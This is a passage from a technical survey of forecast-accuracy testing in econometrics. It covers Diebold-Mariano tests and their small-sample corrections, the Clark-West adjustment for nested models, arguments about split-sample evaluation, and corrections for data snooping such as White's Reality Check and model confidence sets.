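At a 12-month horizon, the original test rejects three times as often as it should, and the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction removes only about half of the excess. The last two rows use the same statistic, so the improvement between them comes entirely from the critical value. With 1,000 forecasts, all four tests reject 5% of the time or less at the 12-month horizon.

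Even with better critical values, a test can easily miss a real difference in accuracy when there are few forecasts. Tests that estimate the long-run variance from autocovariances or waves were each adjusted to reject 5% of the time when the two forecasts were equally accurate. When one forecast was more accurate, these tests detected the difference only 6% to 13% of the time with 75 forecasts, and 61% to 81% of the time with 1,000.

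#### Effects on published comparisons

Coroneo and Iacone compared the US Survey of Professional Forecasters with a random walk. For 40 forecasts of the current quarter's unemployment rate in 2007–2016, the Diebold–Mariano (DM) statistic was 2.83, which looks highly significant. The original formula assumes no serial correlation at this horizon, but consecutive loss differentials had a correlation of 0.67. Including the autocovariances lowered the statistic to 1.81, which is not significant at the 10% level with the fixed-b critical value. Of the five horizons from the current quarter to a year ahead, the survey was significantly better at the 10% level at four under the original test, two under the fixed-b test and one under the fixed-m test.

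The choice of test can also change the conclusion when the statistic barely changes. For output growth over the same 40 quarters, Shin and Schor obtained a statistic of 2.24 with a small bandwidth and normal critical values, and 2.26 with a bandwidth of M = 9 and fixed-b critical values. Only the first test rejects equal accuracy, because the fixed-b critical value is about 2.64. They recommend relying on the fixed-smoothing result when the tests disagree, and plotting the decision for a range of bandwidths. In this example, the fixed-b test rejected only when M was 1, 2 or 3.

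#### Negative variance estimates

The original formula for the long-run variance can give a negative number, which leaves DM undefined. Deviations from the sample mean sum to zero, so γ₀ plus twice the sum of all the other sample autocovariances is zero. Including many of these autocovariances when the sample is short can therefore bring the estimate close to zero or below it.

Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, measured how often the long-run variance estimate is negative. With serially uncorrelated errors and h = 6, it was negative in 42% of simulated samples of 8 forecasts, 22% of samples of 16, 8.5% of samples of 32 and 1.7% of samples of 64. They also simulated a published test of 21 quarterly euro-area inflation forecasts made three years ahead, and the estimate was negative about a third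 of the time.

Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which means automatically rejecting equal accuracy. With 16 forecasts and h = 6, a test meant to falsely reject 10% of the time did so 34% of the time under this rule. Not rejecting when the estimate was negative lowered the rate to 12%, and the fixed-m test had a rate of 9%. Harvey and colleagues recommend the fixed-m test for horizons beyond one period. For one-period forecasts, the estimate can't be negative, and they prefer the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold test because it has more power. With 16 such forecasts, it detected a large difference 82% of the time, compared with 66% for the fixed-m test.

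### When to start the test

An earlier first forecast origin gives more test forecasts, but the early ones come from models fitted to less data. There is no agreed rule for splitting the sample, but Clark and McCracken note that equal halves are fairly common.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose there are 360 months of data, the horizon is one month, and the windows expand. If the coefficients were known, the autoregression's MSPE would be 1, the method's would be 0.8, and their forecast errors would be normal with a correlation of 0.9. The autoregression has 5 coefficients and the method has 20, and estimating them raises each MSPE according to the earlier formula for least squares. The results below are for the case where the two models' estimation errors are independent.

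| First window, months | Test forecasts | Average loss differential | Expected t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 320 | 0.09 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 300 | 0.12 | 1.8 |
| 120 | 240 | 0.14 | 2.1 |
| 240 | 120 | 0.16 | 1.8 |

The test is most likely to detect the improvement if it starts after about 120 months. Starting after 40 months adds 80 forecasts but makes detection less likely, because the method's early forecasts are poor and their errors vary widely. An early start also understates the method's current advantage, which is about 0.17 when all 360 months are used for estimation. A method with more coefficients would need a later start.

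Diebold objects to splitting the sample to compare models, because splitting discards information. He prefers criteria such as AIC and BIC, which use every observation but are hard to apply to a random forest or a neural network.

#### Starting early and weighting the errors

Brooks and colleagues propose starting to forecast as soon as the largest model can be estimated, and giving early errors less weight. They simulated 10,000 samples from each of six models, fitted all six to every sample and picked the one with the lowest weighted MSPE. The largest model had five coefficients, so forecasting began with the sixth observation. They compared this approach with testing on only the last third of the sample. The table shows how often each approach picked the true model in samples of 50 observations, for four of the six models.

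| True model | Early start, equal weights | Early start, weights 1 + log(t) | Last third only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | 99.9% | 99.8% | 80.3% |
| Autoregression with four lags | 90.1% | 95.1% | 98.9% |
| Regression on one predictor | 98.9% | 99.5% | 85.8% |
| Mean that shifts halfway through | 83.3% | 81.0% | 57.8% |

Most of the gain comes from starting early. In DM tests on 50 observations, the same weights raised power only from 62.7% to 64.4%. The labels of two weighting schemes may also be swapped in the simulations, because weights proportional to t barely changed the results even though they vary much more than weights of 1 + log(t). In the study's exchange-rate data, weights proportional to t usually had the larger effect, as expected.

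The early start also brought the DM test's false rejection rate closer to its target in very short samples. With 15 observations and a target of 10%, the rate was 25% on the last third of the sample and about 12% with the early start. But the last third contains only five forecasts, and the critical values came from the normal distribution. Critical values from the t distribution would probably have removed much of the difference.

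The four-lag autoregression is the most relevant case for comparing a flexible method with a simple benchmark. In this case, the late start did better with 25 or more observations, because the early start often favoured the random walk, which has fewer coefficients to estimate. With 25 observations, the late start picked the true model 96% of the time, and the early start with equal weights did so 81% of the time. The simulations cover only one-step forecasts from small models without tuning, so they do not support starting this early with a hundred predictors and a penalty to tune.

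Brooks and colleagues compared exchange-rate forecasts for the German mark from a random walk and an autoregression with 12 lags. The random walk was significantly better over the last 36 months (test statistic 2.20), but not over all 100 months (1.05). They attribute the first result to false rejections in small samples. But in their simulations with 100 observations, starting the test late produced a false rejection rate of only 11%, close to the 10% target.

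A more likely explanation is one or a few very large errors in the first forecasts. If a single differential x is much larger than the rest, the average and its standard error are both about x/P, so the t-statistic is close to 1 however large x is. The autoregression had 13 coefficients, and its first estimation window covered little more than a year of monthly data. The corresponding statistic for the yen was 1.00, and the time-based weighting schemes barely changed either statistic. A minimum window of two or three observations per coefficient, as Pesaran and Timmermann suggest, would have excluded the first forecasts. Researchers should set such a rule before seeing the results, because choosing the start date afterwards is another way to search for a favourable result. If the benchmark is a special case of the method, as the random walk is here, the usual critical values may also be wrong.

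## What is being tested: models or forecasting methods

A significant Diebold-Mariano statistic can support the conclusion that a method's extra predictors carry information about the target, or the different conclusion that its forecasts would have been more accurate in use. The first can be true without the second, because a forecaster has to estimate the predictors' coefficients, and the estimation noise may reduce accuracy by more than the predictors improve it.

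### Two null hypotheses

Kenneth West's theory of 1996 concerns the models themselves. Let β* be the coefficients that the estimates would settle at with unlimited data. If f₁ is the autoregression's forecast and f₂ is the competing model's, West's null hypothesis is

E[(y − f₁(β₁*))² − (y − f₂(β₂*))²] = 0

where E is the expected value. Clark and McCracken call this equal accuracy at the population level, and in earlier work they extended the theory to nested models.

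Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, replaced β* with b(t), the coefficients as the forecaster estimates them at origin t:

E[(y − f₁(b₁(t)))² − (y − f₂(b₂(t)))²] = 0

They call the object of this comparison the "forecasting method". It includes the model, the estimation procedure and the choice of data for estimation.

The answers can differ. Suppose the autoregression has an MSPE of 1, and 20 extra predictors would lower it to 0.90 if their true coefficients were known. Estimating those coefficients from a window of R observations raises the MSPE by a fraction of about 20/R, so the larger model's MSPE is about 1.05 with 120 observations, 1.00 with 180 and 0.94 with 480. West's null is false in all three cases because the predictors are informative. The second null is true at 180 observations, and the autoregression is the better method at 120.

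| | Comparing models | Comparing methods |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | Their values with unlimited data | As estimated at each origin |
| Window and tuning | A nuisance to correct for | Part of what is compared |
| Expanding window | Allowed | Not covered by Giacomini and White |
| Nested models | Need special critical values | Allowed |
| Estimation | Mostly least squares and similar methods | Any procedure with a limited memory |

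A comparison with rolling windows and repeated tuning fits the second null, because the window length, the penalty and the tuning schedule all affect the forecasts that someone choosing a method for next month will use. West's null is more useful to an economist who wants to know whether, say, credit spreads contain any information about future output.

Giacomini and White used their approach to compare three forecasting methods that draw on 146 monthly US series. For four price indexes, none of the three was distinguishable from a univariate autoregression. For four measures of real activity, Bayesian shrinkage appeared best. This method pulls coefficients towards preset values, much as ridge regression does.

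### What a test of methods requires

Giacomini and White's theory assumes that the number of forecasts grows while the longest estimation window stays finite. The estimates therefore never converge to β*, and the comparison still includes estimation noise. An expanding window violates this assumption, so the theory does not cover designs like that of Goulet Coulombe and colleagues.

The same limit applies to tuning. If a researcher uses 120-month windows and re-tunes every 24 months, each forecast depends on at most the latest 143 months of data, which is acceptable. If the researcher instead chose the penalty using all forecast errors since 1980, the forecasts would depend on a growing amount of past data, even if the coefficients were estimated on a rolling window.

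The window should also be short compared with the test sample. Medeiros and colleagues forecast 312 months from windows of 354 and 486 observations, which is far from the situation the theory describes. Clark and McCracken noted in 2010 that there was little simulation evidence on how short the window needs to be.

#### McCracken's objection

In 2020 McCracken objected that the test statistic can grow without limit as forecasts accumulate, even when the null hypothesis is true. This can happen when a forecast is estimated once and never updated. Suppose y has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 1, and the two forecasts are a constant zero and the average of the first 25 observations. Before anyone sees the data, both have an expected MSPE of 1.04. But if those 25 observations happen to average 0.3, the second forecast stays at 0.3 and its MSPE is 1.01. The expected t-statistic is then 0.05√P,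 which reaches 2 after 1,600 forecasts.

The test correctly shows that 0.3 is a better forecast than zero. It does not show that averaging 25 observations is a better method, because it included only one such average. Rolling re-estimation avoids this problem by computing new averages throughout the test. Freezing the hyperparameters partly reintroduces the problem, since every forecast then depends on the outcome of a single search.

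#### Equal accuracy at every date

Another objection concerns a stricter version of the null. Giacomini and White's main proposal is a test of whether the forecaster can predict, from information available at the origin, which method will be more accurate. Under their null, the expected loss differential is zero at every date, given that information. The differential factors into

(y − f₁)² − (y − f₂)² = (f₂ − f₁)(2y − f₁ − f₂)

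so unless the forecasts are identical, its expected value is zero only if the expected outcome lies exactly halfway between them. If the autoregression forecasts 2% inflation and the other method 3%, the best possible forecast must be 2.5%, and the same must hold at every other origin. To simulate data that satisfied their null, Giacomini and White had to set each outcome to the midpoint of the two forecasts plus noise.

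Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, cite work by Yinchu Zhu and Allan Timmermann showing that this null is not valid under rolling estimation unless observations more than one window length apart are independent, which is a restrictive condition.

This is a serious problem for the conditional null, because we learn little from rejecting a hypothesis that could hardly have been true. The average version is much less demanding. In the example with 20 predictors, the methods are equally accurate on average at R = 180, although on a given date one of them can usually be expected to forecast better. The regression used in the conditional test also remains useful for choosing between methods. Giacomini and White regress past loss differentials on variables known at the forecast origin, such as a business-cycle indicator, and pick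 the method with the lower predicted loss at the current date.

#### An alternative for expanding windows

Clark and McCracken developed a test of finite-sample accuracy that also works with expanding windows. As the window grows, a fixed coefficient would eventually outweigh the estimation noise. To keep the predictors' information and the noise in balance, they assume that the extra coefficients are proportional to 1/√R, a mathematical device that isn't meant to describe the economy.

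Their critical values come from a bootstrap, which repeats the comparison on artificial data built so that the two models should be equally accurate. They proved the bootstrap valid with one extra predictor, or with several if the horizon is one period and the error variance is constant. In their simulations, it remained fairly reliable outside those cases. But the theory covers only linear models estimated by least squares, which leaves out most methods that need tuning.

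### Why a larger model starts behind

Suppose that k extra regressors are useless, uncorrelated with each other and have a variance of 1. Least squares still gives each one a nonzero coefficient, with a variance of about s²/R, where s² is the noise variance. The k regressors together therefore add about

k × s²/R

to the MSPE. With 20 regressors and 120 observations, this is 17% of the noise variance. The more exact formula used earlier for normally distributed predictors gives 20/(120 − 21), or 20%, so the approximation is somewhat too low when k is large relative to R.

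Hansen and Timmermann, in *Comment*, derived the same penalty by comparing the fit to the estimation sample with the fit to a second sample of equal size. On average, adding k useless regressors lowers the sum of squared errors by ks² in the estimation sample, where s² is the noise variance, and raises it by ks² in the second sample with the same coefficients. The gap, divided by s², is the 2k in the AIC.

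If the extra coefficients are zero, West's null holds, but the expected MSPE ratio in this example is about 1.17. A researcher who rejects the null only when the ratio is significantly below 1 will therefore almost never reject it. Also, at the true coefficients the two models make identical forecasts, so the loss differential is zero at every date. West's proof that the test statistic is normally distributed requires this differential to have positive variance, so the proof does not apply.

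### The Clark-West adjustment

Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, proposed a correction that needs only the two sets of forecasts and the outcomes. Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors of the autoregression and the larger model. Since e₂ = e₁ − (f₂ − f₁), the loss differential is

e₁² − e₂² = 2e₁(f₂ − f₁) − (f₂ − f₁)²

If the extra predictors are useless, they cannot predict the autoregression's errors, and the first term averages about zero. The second term is never positive, and it is what puts the larger model behind. Clark and West add it back:

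adjusted differential = e₁² − e₂² + (f₂ − f₁)²

The researcher averages this over the test sample and divides the average by its standard error. The test is one-sided, with a critical value of 1.282 at the 10% level or 1.645 at the 5% level. For horizons beyond one period, the standard error must allow for serial correlation.

Suppose the autoregression's MSPE is 1.00, the larger model's is 1.02, and the mean squared difference between their forecasts is 0.05. The adjusted difference is

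1.00 − 1.02 + 0.05 = +0.03

in favour of the larger model, although its forecasts were less accurate. Whether 0.03 is significant depends on the number of forecasts. The adjusted differential equals 2e₁(f₂ − f₁), so if e₁ is roughly independent of the forecast difference, its standard deviation is about √(4 × 1.00 × 0.05) = 0.45. The t-statistic would then pass 1.282 with about 365 forecasts and 1.645 with about 600.

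#### Passing the test with worse forecasts

A positive adjusted difference means that the larger model's forecasts contain something the autoregression misses. A forecaster who moves a share w of the way from the autoregressive forecast to the larger model's has an MSPE of

1.00 − 0.03w + 0.05w²

At w = 1 this is 1.02, so switching completely makes the forecasts worse. At w = 0.3 it is 0.9955, so switching partially improves them slightly. The Clark-West test therefore tests whether the larger model adds anything to the autoregression, which statisticians call an encompassing test. It does not establish that the forecaster should replace the autoregression with the larger model.

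Clark and West's example from US data has the same pattern. They forecast quarterly GDP growth from 1985 to 2004 with a one-lag autoregression, and then with a larger model that added four lags of the Chicago Fed's index of national economic activity. With a rolling window of 67 quarters, the autoregression's MSPE was 3.89 and the larger model's was 3.93. The mean squared difference between the forecasts was just over 1, or about a quarter of the MSPE. The adjusted t-statistic was 2.07, so the test clearly rejected the null.

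Clark and West concluded that the index has predictive content for growth, which is a reasonable reading. But someone who had used the larger model with that window would have forecast slightly less accurately than with the autoregression. The published figures also imply that a plain average of the two forecasts would have had an MSPE of about 3.65, 6% below the autoregression's. (The MSPE of an average is the mean of the two MSPEs minus a quarter of the mean squared difference.)

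The larger model doesn't always beat the smaller one after the adjustment. In their second example, which uses monthly US stock returns from 1964 to 2004, adding the dividend-price ratio to a model with only a constant raised the MSPE from 18.92 to 19.57 with ten-year rolling windows. The adjustment offset this increase almost exactly, leaving a t-statistic of 0.04.

A paper can report both an MSPE ratio above 1 and a significant Clark-West statistic without contradiction, because the ratio measures the accuracy of the method as used, while the statistic tests whether the predictors have predictive content. But these results don't support calling the method "significantly more accurate".

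#### False rejections in simulations

Clark and West tested the adjustment on one-step forecasts in 48 sets of simulations, with 5,000 samples in each set. They modelled the artificial data on stock returns and on GDP growth, and varied the window and the number of forecasts. The extra predictors were useless in every case. The table gives the median false rejection rate across the 48 sets.

| Test | Target 10% | Target 5% |
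|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Adjusted, normal critical value | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| Adjusted, bootstrap critical value | 9.6% | 4.8% |

For the 10% test, the adjusted rate was between 5% and 10% in all 48 sets. In one design with 120-month windows and 720 forecasts, the difference in MSPE averaged −0.24 before adjustment and 0.01 after. With that design's noise variance of 18 and one extra predictor, the k/R rule would give a penalty of only 0.15. The predictor was very persistent, which probably explains the larger penalty.

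An unadjusted test that rarely rejects a true null also has low power. In simulated stock returns with a useful predictor, 120-month windows and 360 forecasts, the unadjusted test detected the predictor 3% of the time and the adjusted test 19%. Even 19% is low, because the predictor lowered the MSPE by only about 5% even with the true coefficients.

The adjusted statistic is not exactly normal in large samples under West's null. Clark and West justify the normal critical values with tables of the true distribution for one-step forecasts with constant error variance. With up to 20 extra predictors and test samples up to 20 times as long as the window, the normal critical value of 1.282 lies between the 90th and 95th percentiles of that distribution, with a few tiny exceptions. They stress that they have no formal proof. The tables also cover far fewer predictors than the 130 in a typical macroeconomic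 dataset.

A fair simulation should use real-time data vintages, but doing so can also invalidate a test designed for unrevised data. Clark and McCracken report that if revisions partly correct random measurement error, the standard statistics for nested models diverge under the null. They developed a variant that restores the normal distribution.

### Penalised and tree-based methods

The algebra of the adjustment holds for any two forecasts, including those from a random forest, but the adjustment is harder to interpret when the models are not estimated by least squares. With least squares, the estimation error in the shared coefficients is about the same in both models, so it largely cancels in f₂ − f₁. A penalised model may also shrink the coefficients on the autoregression's own lags, and then the errors no longer cancel in this way.

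If an autoregression has five coefficients estimated from 120 observations and the noise variance is 1, estimation error adds about 5/120, or 0.042, to its MSPE. A competitor with no useful extra predictors could avoid nearly all of this error if shrinkage brought its estimates of those five coefficients almost exactly to their true values. Its true advantage would be about 0.042, but the Clark-West average would be about 0.083, because the adjustment adds the squared forecast difference a second time. A significant result would then be evidence for shrinkage, not for the predictors. The researcher can check whether shrinkage explains the result by applying the same penalty to the autoregression's lags alone.

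Tree-based methods raise a more basic problem because a forest can't be reduced to an autoregression by setting some coefficients to zero. The two are therefore not nested in the usual sense, and Clark and West's tables don't cover that comparison.

#### Correcting for what the method has learned badly

Quaini (2026), in *Orthogonal inference for machine learning forecasts*, addresses West's null for machine learning. The difficulty depends on whether the method is trained on the same loss that the test uses. If both use squared error, a small mistake of size a in the fitted forecast raises the expected loss by an amount proportional to a², because the expected loss is nearly flat around its minimum. Quaini credits Juan Carlos Escanciano and Ricardo Parra with a theory for this case, which requires the method to learn fast enough.

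The "fast enough" condition is hard to meet in macroeconomics, because the loss from imperfect learning has to be small compared with the standard error of the average loss differential. In the earlier power example with a standard deviation of 0.84, that standard error is 0.077 for 120 forecasts. Estimating coefficients on twenty useless regressors with ten years of monthly data adds 0.17 to the loss, more than twice the standard error.

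The problem is worse if the training and evaluation objectives differ. For example, a researcher might train a lasso on all months but compare forecast errors only in recessions. A mistake of size a can then change the expected loss in proportion to a itself. Quaini removes this first-order effect by adding a correction to each loss, equal to the method's forecast error times a weight. For the lasso, a second lasso estimates that weight on the same training window.

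Quaini simulated two lasso forecasts that were equally accurate at the population level, counting squared errors in only one state of the economy. Each test used 1,000 dates and five successive fits. The table shows how often a test with a 5% target falsely rejected equal accuracy. The range covers 32 to 256 coefficients per lasso.

| Training window | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 55% to 81% | 10% to 13% |
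| 1,000 | 34% to 54% | 7% to 9% |
| 2,000 | 21% to 32% | 6% |

Bootstrapping the uncorrected losses barely helped, since resampling the errors doesn't remove a bias they all share. For neural networks forecasting the probability of an event, the correction cut false rejections from 14.7% to 7.8% in one design. The correction can also reduce power. When both tests were set to the same false rejection rate, the corrected test detected a difference 18% of the time against one alternative in the neural-network experiment, compared with 31% for the uncorrected test.

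These are large improvements, but they leave much of the problem unsolved. Quaini derives the correction for lassos and neural networks but not for trees. The proofs for the lasso assume a penalty set by a formula, although in the simulations it is chosen by cross-validation. When training and evaluation both use squared error, no correction is needed, but the test still fails if the two population forecasts are identical. If a lasso includes the same lags as the autoregression and its extra predictors are all useless, it should converge to the autoregression, so the theory fails under the null hypothesis that most studies want to test.

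#### Adding noise to the test

Corradi and colleagues address coinciding forecasts directly. Their test covers "overlapping" models, which use different predictors but may share all the ones that matter. They add artificial random noise to the Diebold-Mariano statistic:

[√P × d̄ + η × (sum of P random draws)/√P] / √[ω² + η² × (average squared draw)]

Here d̄ is the average loss differential, ω² is its estimated long-run variance, and the draws come from a standard normal distribution. The multiplier η shrinks as the sample grows, so the noise becomes negligible if the models differ. If they coincide, d̄ and ω² shrink towards zero faster than the noise does, and the noise makes the test statistic approximately normal. The researcher can therefore use the usual critical values without knowing which case applies.

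The drawback is that two researchers with identical data can reach different conclusions. If the models coincide, about 5% of researchers will reject equal accuracy purely because of the random numbers they drew. Corradi and colleagues mention that researchers can reduce this risk by repeating the test with several sets of draws and rejecting only if every p-value is below 5%. With three sets, the false rejection rate when the models coincide falls to about one in 8,000, but the test also becomes less able to detect small real differences.

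Their theory covers expanding windows, but it requires models with a fixed set of parameters and forecasts that change smoothly with those parameters. This excludes forests, whose splits jump from one value to another. For a re-tuned forest on a rolling window, the most defensible option is still to compare the forecasts as produced, using critical values suited to small samples, and to draw conclusions only about the forecasting method.

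### Diebold's argument against split samples

Diebold thinks that most researchers who compare models through simulated forecasts are using the wrong tool. His argument runs as follows:

1. He and Mariano designed their test for forecasts from any source, including surveys and financial markets, where there may be no known model. Someone comparing two known models has more to work with and can fit both to the whole sample.
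2. Full-sample tests use more data and so have more power. For nested linear regressions with normal errors, the classical F-test is the most powerful test available, and it uses the residuals from every date. Bayesian comparisons and likelihood-ratio tests also use the full sample.
3. Splitting the sample does not prevent overfitting. A researcher can keep trying models until one does well in the test period, and can also try different dates for the split.
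4. Full-sample criteria such as AIC and BIC can guard against overfitting by penalising complexity.

For a regression with 20 coefficients and 360 observations, AIC in effect multiplies the in-sample mean squared error by 1.12, and BIC multiplies it by 1.39. Both criteria use all the data, and a larger model has to improve the fit enough to offset this penalty.

Diebold still thinks simulated forecasts are useful for studying particular historical episodes, for example to see whether a model's advantage came in recessions. He adds that this requires the data vintages available at the time, which few such studies use.

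#### How much power a split loses

Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, give the second premise strong support. A Wald statistic, W, measures how far a set of estimated coefficients lies from zero relative to its sampling error. They proved that for nested regressions with expanding windows, the sum of the loss differentials divided by the noise variance is approximately

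W(full sample) − W(data before the first forecast) + k × ln(ρ)

where k is the number of extra predictors and ρ is the share of the sample before the first forecast. This version assumes one-step forecasts and a constant error variance. The last term is negative, and it is the same estimation penalty as before, k/R, added up as the window grows. In simulations with 200 observations, the two sides had correlations of 0.93 to 0.98.

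The formula shows that testing with simulated forecasts loses power because it subtracts the evidence in the early data from the total evidence against the null. Hansen and Timmermann calculate that starting the test three-quarters of the way through the sample, instead of one-quarter, reduces power as much as discarding 42% of the data. To test whether the extra coefficients are zero, a researcher should therefore use the full-sample Wald test, which is also easy to adapt to changing error variances.

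#### Is a split sample harder to fool?

Hansen and Timmermann partly disagree with Diebold about overfitting. They simulated a search among regressions with four useless predictors each, using 50 observations. In-sample, a single such regression beats the true model by the 5% critical value 5% of the time. Out-of-sample, a researcher had to search all 4,845 such regressions from 20 candidate predictors to have the same 5% chance. Estimation noise worsens the larger models' out-of-sample forecasts, which makes them less likely to beat the benchmark by luck.

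Clark and West remove the handicap that provides this protection. Hansen and Timmermann point out that their own argument holds for ordinary critical values and is much weaker if the test compensates larger models for their complexity. A Clark-West test is fairer to a predictor chosen in advance, but it also makes it easier for a predictor found by searching to pass.

#### Changing relations

Unstable coefficients are a better reason to simulate forecasts. Suppose a predictor with variance 1 has a coefficient of 0.5 for the first 200 periods and zero for the next 200, and the noise variance is 1. A full-sample regression estimates a coefficient of about 0.25 with a t-statistic of about 5, which looks like firm evidence that the predictor is useful. But in simulated forecasts of the second half with an expanding window, using the predictor raises the MSPE by about 12.5%, because the estimated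 coefficient falls only slowly from 0.5 to 0.25.

Clark and McCracken consider this the strongest argument for out-of-sample methods. Forecasting step by step can reveal changes in predictive ability that a full-sample test of a constant coefficient would average out. A full-sample test for breaks might also detect this break, so instability does not refute Diebold's second premise in general. But the researcher would have to think of testing for one, and would still not know how much the break reduced the accuracy of a forecaster who was unaware of it.

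#### When the method is the question

Diebold's premises concern the choice between models, and they are much less persuasive when the aim is to choose a forecasting method. In the example with 20 informative predictors and a ten-year window, a sufficiently powerful full-sample test would correctly favour the larger model, but a forecaster who used that model would have a higher MSPE. More data for the test would not fix this, because the test does not measure how well the models forecast when they are estimated on ten years of data. In both papers, Hansen and Timmermann accept that interest in forecasting performance, including the effect of estimation error, is a legitimate reason for out-of-sample comparisons, even with some loss of power.

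Diebold's original approach suits comparing forecasting methods better than his criticism might suggest. It takes forecast errors as given and makes assumptions only about their loss differential. It can therefore evaluate a re-tuned rolling method in the same way as a survey forecast, provided the loss differential is stable enough for its average to be meaningful.

For linear regressions, Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both in-sample and out-of-sample results. If a model forecasts well in the simulation but fits the full sample poorly, its success is more likely to be luck. This check is less useful for a random forest, which can fit its training data closely whether or not the predictors have any predictive value.

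## Searching over methods, windows and test periods

The usual 5% significance level assumes that the researcher chose a single comparison in advance. Suppose 20 independent methods are all exactly as accurate as the autoregression. If the researcher tests each one at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The number of comparisons grows quickly because the choices multiply. Six methods, four horizons, five targets, three window lengths and two start dates make 720 comparisons. If no method is better than the benchmark, about 36 will look significantly better by chance at the 5% level. Comparisons in the same study are usually correlated, so the false successes cluster, but their expected number stays the same.

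The problem arises when the researcher looks at the test errors and then decides what to report. Re-tuning or choosing a window at each forecast origin does not cause this problem, because it uses only past errors.

*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) compares such searches to a newsletter scam. A swindler writes to 10,240 people, telling half that the stock market will rise next week and half that it will fall. Each week, only the people who received the correct forecast get another one, again split in half between rise and fall. After ten weeks, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row and may be willing to pay for the next.

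### White's Reality Check

The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons. It is valid however the methods are related, but too severe when many of them make similar forecasts. White's alternative tests the null hypothesis that even the best method in the search is no more accurate than the benchmark. It has four steps:

1. Calculate each method's average loss differential, d̄ₖ, over the P test forecasts. The test statistic V is the largest value of √P × d̄ₖ.
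2. Draw an artificial test sample from the original dates. Draw them in blocks to preserve serial correlation, and use the same dates for every method to preserve the correlation between methods.
3. Calculate the new averages, subtract the original ones, and find the largest value of √P × (d̄ₖ* − d̄ₖ).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of these artificial maxima that exceed V.

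Subtracting the original averages makes every method as accurate as the benchmark, on average, in the artificial data. The maxima therefore show how far the best of many methods would beat the benchmark by chance alone. White uses blocks of random length, which should be longer when serial correlation is stronger. The procedure needs only the forecast errors, so the researcher doesn't have to refit any models.

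White tried it on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index. He fitted a regression on every possible set of three from 29 indicators of the kind traders calculate from past prices, giving 3,654 models. The benchmark forecast was the average past return. The test covered 758 days from June 1991 to May 1994.

| Measure | Best model | Benchmark | p-value ignoring the search | Reality Check p-value |
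|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.006373 | 0.006410 | 0.107 | 0.367 |
| Direction forecast correctly | 54.7% | 50.8% | 0.004 | 0.204 |

Without a correction, the best model's ability to forecast direction looks highly significant. By the Reality Check, a search of this size would produce an equally good result about one time in five even if all the models were useless. The Bonferroni p-value would be 1. The Reality Check is less severe because many of the models share indicators and make similar forecasts. It raises the p-value about as much as 63 independent tests would, far fewer than 3,654.

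In this example, the benchmark is nested in all 3,654 regressions, which causes the same theoretical problem as in a test of a single nested pair. Clark and McCracken developed a version of the Reality Check for nested models and applied it to stock returns and inflation. *The White Reality Check and Some of Its Recent Extensions* (Corradi and Swanson, 2011) reviews other versions, including some that allow for estimation error.

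### Hansen's test of superior predictive ability

Adding bad methods to the search can make the Reality Check miss a good one. Suppose one method has a t-statistic of 2.2, which gives a one-sided p-value of 1.4%. The researcher then adds 19 independent methods that are clearly worse than the benchmark and whose loss differentials have the same variance as the first method's. The bootstrap treats all 19 as if they were as good as the benchmark, so the p-value rises to about 24%.

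Peter Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability has the same null hypothesis but makes two changes. It divides each average loss differential by its standard error, so that one erratic method can't dominate the maximum. It also rules out a method as a possible winner if its t-statistic is below −√(2 ln ln P), which is −1.77 with 120 forecasts. If all 19 bad methods fall below that threshold, the p-value returns to about 1.4%. When Hansen applied the test to a large set of regression forecasts of annual US inflation, it rejected the random-walk benchmark.

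A rejection by either test means that at least one method beats the benchmark. It does not show that the second-best or third-best method also does, although later stepwise versions of the tests can identify several methods that do. Both tests correct only for the methods the researcher includes, so the tested set must include the failed variants that were left out of the paper.

### The model confidence set

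Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, use no benchmark and look for the group of methods that could plausibly be the best. They start with all the methods and test the null hypothesis that every method has the same expected loss. For each method, they divide the gap between its average loss and the group's average by a bootstrap standard error. The test statistic is the largest of these ratios, and its distribution under the null is also estimated by bootstrap. If the test rejects the null, they remove the method with the largest ratio and repeat the test on the rest. The methods that remain when the test no longer rejects form the confidence set. With enough data, a 95% set contains the best method at least 95% of the time.

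A method stays in the set unless there is enough evidence to remove it, so a short test sample can leave less accurate methods in the set. In the earlier example, one method's MSPE is 10% below the autoregression's, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. With 120 independent forecasts, the test detects the difference 26% of the time, so the autoregression stays in the 95% set about 74% of the time. With 60 forecasts, it stays about 85% of the time.

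*Model confidence sets for forecasting models*, an early version of this work, applies the procedure to US inflation forecasts by Stock and Watson. For the period before 1984, the set contained only a few models, notably versions of the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment or output. The data after 1984 were less informative and the set was large, so inclusion in it is much weaker evidence for a model. The random walk was excluded from both sets, which is stronger evidence than any model's inclusion.

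In the US inflation study by Medeiros and colleagues, only ridge regression, the random forest and two hybrids of the forest with linear methods were in the confidence set at every horizon. These were 50% sets, which are smaller than sets at higher confidence levels but guarantee only an even chance of containing the best method. In the example with 120 forecasts, a 50% set would drop the autoregression about 74% of the time and the better method about 2% of the time. The study's sets contained fewer models in 1990–2000 than in 2001–2015, although the earlier period had fewer forecasts (132 compared with 180). Monthly inflation was about twice as volatile in the later period, which probably made the methods harder to separate.

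### Several horizons at once

A researcher who tests twelve horizons separately can report only those that favour the new method. Medeiros and colleagues report average p-values across horizons, but an average of p-values is not a valid p-value. They therefore also use a test by Rogier Quaedvlieg that covers all the horizons together.

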